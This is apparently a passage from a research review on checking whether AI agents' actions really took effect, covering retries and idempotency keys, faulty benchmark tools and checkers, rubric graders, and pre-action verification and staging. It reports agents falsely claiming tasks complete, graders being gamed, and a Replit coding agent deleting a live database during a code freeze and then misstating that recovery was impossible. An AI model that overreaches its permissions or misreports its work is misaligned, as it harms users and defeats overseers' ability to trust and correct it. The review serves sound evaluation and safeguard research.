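A separate test on the customer task, at the medium fault level, was meant to show which part of the wrapper helped. An agent that simply retried succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. With the full wrapper, the figures were 72% and 28%. With a version that checked the state but never retried, they were 80% and 20%. The difference between the last two may be noise, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from checking. Retrying can repair a real failure, but it also gives the agent another chance to duplicate the effect.

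### When checking can't help

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine newer models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar work. Li instructed the models to make every action happen exactly once. When an action had gone through but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. A wrapper that enforced the check therefore made almost no difference. In runs with a fault, Claude Opus 5.5 got every effect exactly right 77% of the time, whether or not it used the wrapper.

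The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs in which the first request was still on its way. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose the refund tool accepts no keys and a call times out. Either the airline never received the request, or the request is in a queue and will go through after a delay δ. The refund list is empty in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must send the request again within some time T. Let λ be the time a new refund takes to appear in the list. If

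δ > T + λ

then the agent sees exactly the same evidence in the second case until it retries. It therefore retries there too, and the airline pays £840.

If the airline guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long, plus λ, before checking. Few services guarantee one, and without it, waiting is slow and unreliable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking got every effect exactly right in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

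Keys make a retry safe even when no one knows what happened to the first request. When Li let every tool that needed keys accept them, the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives the general rule that a retry is justified if the first attempt has definitely ended without any effect, or if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no additional effect. The guarantee applies only to the same operation with the same contents, and only while the service remembers the key, which is 24 hours in the paper's test. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) adds that the service must reserve the key while the first request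 is pending. If the service checks new keys only against those of completed requests, the retry can go through first and the original can then go through as well.

Agents can also pick the wrong key. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a second, invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it retried with the correct one in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the correct key in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Software that stores the original key and attaches it to every retry would remove the agent's need to choose.

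Li also found that an unreliable check can be worse than none. In runs where a fault hid an action that had gone through or was about to, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes that had no key but could be looked up afterwards. They duplicated only 13% of the writes they had no way to look up, because they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. Across all the models, the agent reported at the end that the task was complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

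### Correcting a false belief about completion

Reading the state can also correct an agent's final report to the user. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested this with tools that sometimes reported success when the requested result was missing, or failure when it was already there. Each comparison held the task, model and fault constant and varied only whether the agent could check the postcondition against the actual state.

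Across 144 such comparisons, the check reduced the share of runs that ended with a false claim by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction varied widely by model, from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was able to use the check, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors.

In a smaller test of 27 comparisons, the tool did only part of the work but its reply overstated what it had completed. The check raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points. Wang deliberately triggered these faults, so the figures measure how much a check helps when a reply is wrong, not how often replies are wrong in everyday use.

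### Tools that don't do what they report

The failures described so far came from faults that researchers injected, but a tool can also be wrong every time because of a mistake in its code. In the audit mentioned earlier, Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools, drawn from four benchmarks, that are supposed to change the state.

They wrote a contract for each tool, mostly from text that the agent can see, such as the tool's description. For three of the benchmarks, a program then called each tool with inputs that met its preconditions and with inputs that broke them, and compared the state before and after. The researchers checked MedAgentBench, the fourth, by reading its code. They confirmed seven defects:

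| Benchmark | Task of the tool | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Add data to a phone line | Refuses if the line isn't active | Adds the data and bills for it |
| τ²-bench, airline | Cancel a reservation | Frees the seats | Leaves the seats taken |
| AgentDojo | Change a scheduled payment | Can make it recurring or one-off | Can't make it one-off, but reports an update |
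| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Records the end time | Omits it from the record but repeats it in the reply |
| AgentDojo | Invite someone to Slack | Sends an invitation to their email address | Never uses the address |
| MM-ToolSandbox | List activity in a payment app | Sorts it as requested | Ignores the requested order |
| MedAgentBench | Write to a patient's record | Saves the entry | Saves nothing but reports success |

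The telecom tool's description requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. In one test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the benchmark would detect the defect. They took the 1,120 generated tasks whose reference solutions use this tool and edited each solution to suspend the line before buying the data and reactivate it afterwards. All 1,120 edited runs received full marks. When the researchers repaired the tool so that it refused the purchase, all 1,120 failed. None of the original solutions buys data for an inactive line, so the test shows that the benchmark can give full marks to runs that depend on the defect, but not that any published score is wrong.

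### MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench tests agents on 300 tasks involving patient records. Half of the tasks can require the agent to record a measurement or order a test, referral or drug. When the agent sends such a request, it receives a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the benchmark never forwards the request to the record server, so the records don't change.

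*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) discloses this simplification. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and leaving its records unchanged avoids restarting it for every task. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that the agent receives a false report and that the grader then relies on it. The grader uses the success message in the trace to find the writes it should grade, then checks their contents. It doesn't check the records for the new entry in any of the 150 action tasks.

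The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether an agent sent the right request. A real server might reject that request or save only part of it. The design could also penalise careful agents, because an agent that looked up its new drug order would find nothing and might reasonably send the order again.

Later work still uses this environment. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a second version of MedAgentBench improved the agent's instructions and tools but left the environment unchanged, and reported 91% success with GPT-4.1. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same tasks, and its judges assess proposed orders, not completed ones. By contrast, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives each task its own record server and queries it after the run, for example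 to confirm that a prescription has the right drug, dose and frequency.

### What the audit could miss

The audit's program couldn't evaluate 96 of the 180 contract conditions for τ²-bench, because none of its test calls produced a state in which it could check them. The share was much lower for the first seven AgentDojo tools (11 of 60) and for MM-ToolSandbox (4 of 27).

The program also caught only 11 of the 51 defects that the researchers planted to test it. In 29 of the 33 clear misses, a condition covered the defect but no test call exposed it. A tool that passed the audit may therefore still be faulty.

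False alarms were less of a problem. In tests with planted defects, all 25 of the program's alarms were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases chosen to look like defects. In one, it gave a hotel-booking tool the same date in two formats, got identical results, and reported that the tool ignored the date.

The 34 tools included some the researchers already knew to be faulty, so the seven defects among them can't be used to estimate how common such defects are. The researchers later covered all 25 tools in AgentDojo that change state, and at least five didn't match their descriptions.

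They found nearly all the original defects by reading the code, and running the tools mostly confirmed them. The clearest evidence that the program can find something new comes from a later test on 12 more AgentDojo tools. According to one tool's description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the program found that the event is still listed.

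## How the kind of action changes what can be checked

The kind of action determines where the evidence is, how closely two results have to match, and whether a program can compare them without a model's judgment. For example, a query to the airline's database can confirm that an agent cancelled R1, but no query can confirm that a robot put a suitcase down safely or that a report on fuel costs is sound.

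| Action | Where the evidence lies | What counts as the same result | Tolerance needed | Does a model have to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database record | The rows before and after | The same values in the fields that matter | None, apart from generated identifiers and times | No, unless free text matters |
| File or code change | The saved file, or the program's behaviour when it runs | The same content, or the same behaviour | Some for formatting, a lot for how the code is written | Rarely |
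| Message | The service's record of sent messages | The right recipient, the right number of messages and the same meaning | None for recipient and number, a lot for wording | Only for the wording |
| Purchase | The seller's order and payment records | The same item, quantity and address, within the price limit | A price ceiling, and sometimes substitutes | Only for substitutes |
| On-screen setting | The stored setting, or the display if nothing else is readable | The same effect for the user | A range, if several stored values look the same | Only if the display is the sole evidence |
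| Physical movement | Positions and contacts in a simulator, or cameras and sensors on a real robot | Objects in an acceptable arrangement | Distances, angles and time | Usually not in a simulator, often on a real robot |
| Written document | The document and its sources | The same criteria met, perhaps in entirely different words | A lot | Yes for quality, no for format and arithmetic |

A message such as a refund confirmation has to go to the right customer exactly once, but it can be worded in many ways. Benchmarks often avoid judging the wording by specifying the exact text. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has 116 tasks for agents that operate an Android phone. Its text-message task supplies both the phone number and the full message, so the checker only has to look for that message in the phone's database. A real user is more likely to write "tell Jane I'm running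 late", and then someone has to judge whether the agent's message does that.

The main difficulty in checking purchases is getting access to the shop's records. *MobileWorld*, another phone benchmark, includes a chat app and a shop. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), the benchmark checks its 201 tasks by methods such as querying the apps' databases and reading their local storage, without using a model as judge. It can do this because it runs its own copies of the apps. A customer's checker can't query a real shop's database, so it would have to rely on an order page or a confirmation email.

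### Reading the state beneath an app

When an agent works by tapping and typing, the simplest check is to look at the final screen. But that screen can show edited text that the agent never saved, or fail to show a setting that the agent changed on another page. A software update can also move or rename what the checker looks for.

AndroidWorld mostly checks tasks by reading what the apps have stored. A developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge gives its checkers access to the phone's files, app databases and system settings. The checkers therefore read the same data that an app will load the next time it opens. Because many apps store data in similar ways, one function that tests whether a file exists works for note-taking apps, file managers and media players, and another looks for added or deleted rows in any app that uses a common type of database. AndroidWorld uses the display only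 where reading the stored state is impractical. For example, when the task is to set a timer without starting it, the checker reads the time from the list of elements on the screen.

In November 2026, *Coati* (2026) still used these checks to measure how often phone agents declared a task complete after failing it.

A checker that reads stored state can still be too strict. *ScopeAct* (2026) identifies five AndroidWorld task templates whose checkers reject valid results. In two of them, the task is to set the screen to maximum brightness. The checker requires a stored value of 255, but the settings page shows 100% for anything from 249 to 255, so an agent can set the brightness to 100% and still fail. The stored value is more precise than the display, and a tolerance based on the display would have prevented the error. In another template, the requested filename already ends in ".m4a" and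 the checker adds ".m4a" again, so it looks for the wrong file. Correcting the five templates changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's 348 results.

### When only the screen is available

If an app keeps its data on a company's server, or only a recording of the run survives, a model usually has to judge the outcome from screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such methods, each with five models, on 931 phone runs that people had labelled. The judges matched the human labels in 76% to 91% of runs. Agreement was 76% to 84% for a method given only the last screenshot and its list of screen elements, and 85% to 91% for a simple judge given 48 screenshots from across the run.

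The people labelling the runs agreed in 88.4% of pairwise comparisons before they discussed their differences, so the best judges did about as well as could be expected. However, the people also worked from recordings, so if an edit looked saved but wasn't, they and the model would probably have made the same mistake.

In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judging model can inspect the current screen and read files, databases and settings after the agent stops. The system uses the recording to check what the agent attempted, the current screen to check what is visible, and the stored state to check what persisted. The agent's own report of success isn't enough to confirm a requirement.

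| Environment | Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshots only | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Screenshots only | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% |

VeriCUA halved the rate of false acceptances in both environments. It also gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, which the table counts as rejections. These rejections may explain part of the improvement on OSWorld, where VeriCUA recognised slightly fewer successes, but they can't explain the AndroidWorld result, where it recognised many more. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading stored state, because VeriCUA also made many checks while the other judge made only one. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checkers, which also make mistakes.

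### An audit of 150 failure verdicts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Failure verdicts | Agent failed | Good result rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
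|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (company support software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 122 (81.3%) | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

Dong and colleagues put the rate of wrong verdicts at 15.3%, counting both false rejections and broken tasks. The errors depended on the evidence each benchmark uses. WebArena partly compares answers as text, and it rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld checks the final state of the machine, and its errors mostly came from valid solutions that the checker's author hadn't foreseen. One of its tasks concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench relies on the live web, where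 agents ran into dead search engines and tests meant to block bots.

The overall share of wrong verdicts is uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong and one group of people marked 20.2%. Without screenshots, the number of false rejections found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

The audit sampled only runs that had received a failure verdict, so it can't measure how often a checker wrongly passes a run. For example, none of the 24 WorkArena verdicts in the sample was clearly wrong, but Abrich showed that WorkArena's form checker can pass runs with unrequested changes.

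Two smaller checks re-examined accepted runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of every run that a cleaned-up version of OSWorld had passed in its experiments. The audit found no false acceptances, but each of two annotators found at least 35 false rejections. In one, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at D, but the test checked only column C. People also make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 web runs that earlier annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of these, the task was to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen one with a mobile screenshot.

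### Geometric tests for physical actions

A simulator records the position of every object, so a program can check a simulated robot's work without a camera. But a robot never puts an object in exactly the same place twice. Comparing positions with a reference state would reject almost every run, so the checker tests whether distances and angles fall within set limits. In one task from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The test is:

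horizontal distance from object to stand < 3 cm ∧ both grippers have received the command to open

The test doesn't check the object's height or whether it touches the stand. A robot holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand therefore passes as soon as it commands its gripper to open, before the mouse has left its fingers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found this error in an audit of three benchmarks published in November 2026. "Phantom success" is their term for a false acceptance and "silent failure" their term for a false rejection. Their system, SimAudit, works in four stages:

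1. A language model describes what the instruction requires, then separately describes what the checker's code accepts.
2. It uses the differences to propose up to four states that the checker might judge wrongly.
3. It writes a program that creates each state in the simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the original checker.
4. Another model, which can't see the code, looks at images of the scene and decides whether the result satisfies the instruction.

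The audit covered 142 tasks and produced 568 proposals. In 183 cases, the checker gave the verdict that the model had predicted. Reviewing the images and removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures. Two people examined all 61 and agreed with every one.

| Cause | Defects | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A task to shake a bottle passes once the robot has lifted it 3 cm | False acceptance |
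| Indirect signal | 16 | The checker reads the command to open the gripper, not whether the gripper has let go | Either |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | A figure 8 fails because the robot placed it upside down, which looks the same | False rejection |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | False acceptance |
| Success that doesn't last | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is falling over | False acceptance |

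The kind of error varied by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, which simulates kitchen tasks, 17 of the 18 defects were false acceptances. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 were false rejections. RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 false acceptances and 11 false rejections. An earlier manual audit, which Song and colleagues cite, found 22 bugs in LIBERO and several other benchmarks, and a robot could pass some of the tasks without grasping anything.

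Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers. The new versions measure the force between the gripper and the object instead of reading commands, test only what the instruction requires, and accept a result only after it has lasted one second. They still accepted 1,233 demonstrations by the benchmarks' scripted experts, which suggests the repairs didn't make the tasks unreasonably strict.

SimAudit searched for defects, so its 61 cases don't show how often robots encounter them. To measure that, Song and colleagues scored the same runs of published robot-control models with the old and new checkers. Success rates fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points on RoboTwin 2.0 and rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points on RoboDojo, where one model had the largest gain, from 30.0% to 39.1%. No rankings changed, but success rates on single tasks could change much more. When the task was to click a bell, one model's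 rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper had usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

### Thresholds missing from the instruction

A reasonable limit can still be missing from the robot's instructions. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, had Claude Opus 5 write its own control programs for simulated robots, then analysed 413 failed runs on three benchmarks. In 79 of them, the agent had done what it took the instruction to mean and checked the result, but the checker required something the instruction didn't mention. In another 19, the checker contradicted the instruction. These 98 runs make up 24% of the failures.

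In 14 runs, the agent had to open a drawer. It pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 mm, but the checker required more than 140 mm. In seven other runs, the agent had to put a wine bottle on a rack. It laid the bottle along a groove so that it wouldn't roll off, but the checker required the base of the bottle to be in a band 22 mm wide at the foot of the rack.

Not all of the 79 are false rejections. Someone who says "open the drawer" might be satisfied with 136 mm but not with 62 mm, depending on what they want to take out. The 19 contradictions are clearer. In nine of them, the instruction was to put the left moka pot on the stove, but the checker looked for the one on the right. In eight more, the robot had to fit a 100 mm wide mug into a 55 mm slot.

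Robots that learn from demonstrations can learn a threshold that nobody has written down. When Chu and colleagues replayed 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks, the drawer ended up open by a median of 156 mm out of a possible 160 mm. A robot that copies these demonstrations will usually pass the check, but an agent that gets only the written instruction has to guess how far to open the drawer. Writing "open the drawer fully" would remove most of the doubt.

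The share of such failures ranged from 59 of 104 on LIBERO-PRO to 38 of 302 on RoboCasa365, so 24% is not a general rate. Chu and colleagues classified the runs by reading them, and the 79 include five uncertain cases.

### Judging a real robot from video

Outside a simulator, a program has no list of objects' exact positions. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, note that software usually comes with tests that are easy to rerun, while for a physical task someone has to build a way to judge the result, and every trial takes up robot time. Many developers therefore have a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, judge a recording of the task.

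*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them with real robots. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as pushing a peg fully into a hole.

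When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, causing false acceptances. Longer reasoning didn't help, but cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.4 points. The test didn't include the newest models, which may do better, though no model can detect a contact that the camera doesn't show. Other sensors may help more. In one of Chu and colleagues' simulated runs, the agent detected that it had failed to grasp a ketchup bottle partly by measuring the gap between the robot's fingers.

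### Rubrics for written documents

Two good reports on the same question may share no sentences, so comparing a report with a reference text won't show whether it is good. Developers instead write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a model grade the report against it.

Outcomes, an Anthropic feature in which a second model, the grader, checks an agent's work, uses this method. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a description of the task and a rubric. The grader scores each criterion separately, and the agent revises the document until it meets the rubric or reaches the limit on rounds, which the user can set as high as 20. These two results have different codes, so other software can tell an unfinished document from an accepted one. A third code means that the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because it contradicts the description.

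The grader works in a separate context window, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. This should protect it from the confident explanations that misled the judges in Advani's study. But the grader isn't fully independent. As Nowicki and Bhat explain, it uses the same model and tools as the agent. If the model misunderstands an accounting term, the agent and the grader may both get it wrong.

*New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop in Anthropic's tests. It gives no details of how Anthropic measured success. If a similar grader scored the tests, part of the gain could come from the agent tailoring its work to that kind of grader.

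### Mechanical lines and lines that need judgment

Anthropic's example rubric is for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates what a company is worth today from the cash it is expected to produce in the future. The table paraphrases some of the rubric's lines and separates what ordinary code could test from what needs judgment.

| Criterion | Mechanical part | Part that needs judgment |
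|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecast covers at least five years | Count the years | None |
| Growth assumptions are stated and reasonable | Find the stated rates | Whether they are reasonable |
| Margins follow past trends, or the document justifies the difference | Calculate past and forecast margins | Whether the justification is convincing |
| Inputs to the discount rate have a source or a justification | Find a citation | Whether the source supports the number |
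| Long-run growth doesn't exceed that of the economy | Compare two numbers | Which forecast of the economy to use |
| Everything is in one spreadsheet with clearly labelled sheets | Count the files and read the labels | Whether the labels are clear |
| Key assumptions have their own sheet | Look for a sheet called "Assumptions" | Whether it contains the key ones |

The line about long-run growth shows how useful a mechanical test can be. One common formula for the company's value after the forecast period is

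value = C × (1 + g) / (r − g)

Here C is the last forecast year's cash flow, r is the discount rate and g is the rate at which cash flow grows forever after that year. If C is £100 million and r is 9%, a growth rate of 2% gives about £1.5 billion and a rate of 6% gives about £3.5 billion. A small change in g can therefore more than double the estimate. A program can reject an impossible g without assessing the company.

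A valuation can meet every line of the rubric and still be wrong. The rubric has no line about taxes, so a spreadsheet that doesn't subtract them could pass.

Vague wording causes a different problem by letting the grader approve a document without really checking it. Nowicki and Bhat call this the default failure. Their example brief on car charging also has to cover demand charges, the fees that a utility bases on peak power use. A grader asked only whether the brief covers these charges can find a paragraph on the subject and approve the brief, whereas one told to find a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs has to produce a number. In their run, the more specific wording led the grader to send back the first draft, which discussed the charges without giving a figure.

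The rubric also asks separately whether each cited page loads, whether the quotation appears on it word for word, and whether the quotation supports the claim. Code could answer the first two questions, and only the third needs a model. Keeping the third separate prevents a working page and a matching quotation from being counted as support for the claim.

### How well graders agree with people

Recent studies measure how often model graders and people give the same verdict, with mixed results. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three models applied rubrics to financial reports, each making 4,052 judgments. A model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 81.1% for two analysts. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers longer research reports, models scored 0.72 to 0.76 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the human verdicts,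 at least 0.12 below the best agreement between people. Allowing partial credit lowered the models' scores by about 0.2, which is a good reason to write criteria that a document either meets or doesn't.

Overall scores are harder to interpret. For essays, *iRULER* (2026) measured automated graders' agreement with two writing tutors on a scale that penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement was 0.88 for a grader that used a rubric and 0.76 for one that didn't. For answers to business cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.54 between automated and human scores. Yet the experts in that study rated 96% of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, so finding a grade acceptable is evidently a much less demanding test than giving the same grade.

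Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *FinResearchBench II*, disagreement among the three models was a useful warning sign, because the analysts also disagreed on 60% of those items. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when models rewrote rubrics to make them clearer, without human verdicts to guide them, the graders agreed more with each other, though no more with people.

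## Checking before, during or after the action

Checking after the action works for a weak report, which a grader can send back for another draft, but not for an action the checker can't reverse, such as a payment. If the agent cancels R2 by mistake and another customer buys the seat, a check of the database afterwards will find the error too late to prevent it. The alternatives are to check before the action, which requires predicting its effect, or to hold the effect in a staging area and test it before it becomes real.

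### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show all proposed changes before making them. Apparently no software enforced the freeze or this instruction.

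Lemkin got the data back. The university blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article reporting that Replit was able to recover it. The agent had told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it at first. But Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out.

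Comparing the database before and after would have revealed the deletion at once, but only the rollback could restore the data. Replit's chief executive promised to improve rollback and to separate development databases from live ones, which would keep an agent working on an app away from the app's live data.

### Predicting the effect

Soteria's monitor and RefineAct both check a call before it runs. Checking only the present state, such as whether a file exists, is easier than predicting what a valid call will do. *StateMirror*, which tests preconditions that concern only the present state, took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action. Its warnings were right 94% of the time, and it caught 72% of the invalid calls.

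*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) argues for checking actions in mobile apps before they are carried out. A model that sees the screen after a tap can judge the tap more accurately, but by then the agent may have made a payment or sent a message. A model that judges beforehand has to predict what the tap will do, which can be as hard as choosing it. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model judged each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge every step of a 19-step task correctly only about 38% of the time.

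Their system, VeriSafe Agent, gets its predictions from the app. The app's developer adds code, usually 5 to 10 lines for each kind of state, that intercepts a tap and returns the values it would change. A language model translates the user's instruction into rules once, at the start. Each rule is a Horn clause:

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o

The agent may carry out objective o only if every condition p holds. Suppose the user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 p.m. today, or nothing if there is no table. In simplified form, the rules are:

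1. name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available → Reserve
2. Reserve ∧ reservation succeeded → Done
3. name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ not available → Done

If the agent chooses restaurant S, rule 1 fails and VeriSafe Agent blocks the reservation. Rule 2 needs a check afterwards, because only the restaurant's reply shows whether the reservation succeeded. Rule 3 is looser than the request, because the task counts as done if the agent tries 6 p.m. and finds no table, even if there is a table at 5.30.

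A false condition doesn't always mean a mistake, since an agent buying three apples may have to add them one at a time. For ordinary steps, VeriSafe Agent therefore gives a warning and lets the agent go ahead if it repeats the action. It enforces the full rule only for actions that directly achieve an objective, such as making the reservation. But the agent itself marks these actions, so if it failed to mark the reservation, it would get only the warning.

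Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 apps, with a recorded sequence of actions for each instruction. Half the instructions matched their recordings, and the researchers had altered the other half so that they didn't. The table shows how often each checker was right.

| Checker | 250 simple cases | 50 complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging before each action | 80.4% | 68% |
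| GPT-4o, judging after each action | 94.8% | 76% |
| VeriSafe Agent | 95.6% | 88% |
| VeriSafe Agent with stored conditions | 99.2% | 94% |

When GPT-4o could see the result, it did nearly as well on the simple cases as the basic version of VeriSafe Agent. The last row applies only if the system already has a list of suitable conditions from earlier translations.

In a separate test on 25 complex tasks, an agent completed 10 unaided, 19 with VeriSafe Agent and 23 with the stored conditions. Feedback from the GPT-4o judges didn't help the agent complete any of the tasks it had failed, though a newer model would probably judge better. The researchers labelled the apps' screens by hand because they didn't have the source code, so the results don't show how well app developers would do this work.

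### Silent failures and abstention

How cautious should a check be when it is unsure? Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measures the trade-off. Let T be the target, meaning the effect the action should have, and R the realised effect. There are three possible outcomes:

- *Success*: R = T.
- *Clean failure*: the check refuses the action, or the action has no effect, and the agent finds out.
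- *Silent failure*: the action takes effect, but R ≠ T and there is no error message.

A check then has two scores:

applicability = (actions admitted and correct) / (all actions)

safety = 1 − (silent failures) / (actions admitted)

A check that blocks every action causes no silent failures but is useless. A check can abstain when the evidence is unclear, and its designer has to decide whether the action then goes ahead.

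Althoubi tested this on 640 edits to Python files, specifying the correct result of each edit in advance. He shifted or reindented the code before applying each edit to imitate a file that changes after the agent has read it.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

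An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 gives no way to check whether those are still the right lines. Quoting the text to be replaced makes this check possible, but after a small change there is often no exact match. Accepting the closest match solves that problem for single edits, but it failed silently 39% of the time when an edit had several parts.

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts an inexact match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best one. Otherwise it refuses to apply the edit. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the method that uses the closest match. Robust-Apply makes sense when nothing else would catch a wrong edit, but a developer with good tests might reasonably choose the closest-match method.

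By contrast, Althoubi's checker for shell commands allows a command when it can't determine whether the command is valid. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. Abstaining on one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false alarms to 7% without missing any more errors. However, none of the invalid commands in the test used that kind of option, so the test couldn't show whether abstaining would let such errors through.

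These checks show that an action can run as written, not that the user wants it. A call to cancel R2 would pass because R2 is a real, active booking. A booking's position in a list can change, just as a line number can, so an agent that cancels "the first booking in the list" may cancel the wrong one. If the agent sends the booking number with the expected date and price, the airline's software can refuse the call when those details don't match.

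### Staging a whole task

When an effect is hard to predict, the agent can produce it somewhere it doesn't yet count. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, group all the tool calls for one task into a "semantic transaction" with three phases:

1. *Prepare*: Cordon applies changes to files and other local data in a separate copy, the shadow state, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox.
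2. *Validate*: Cordon checks the staged changes and waiting messages together, along with a record of which data went into each.
3. *Commit or abort*: if the checks pass, Cordon makes the local changes real and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

The rule for committing is

commit → valid ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E contains the external effects, and W and D contain the local writes and deletions.

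Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the password may end up in the message.

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks by pairing nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of the existing defences, each tested on five tasks, stopped 14 effects in time and detected another five too late. The researchers' own system, Cordon, stopped all 45. Because they also designed the tasks, this shows that Cordon handles the risks it was built for, but not how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

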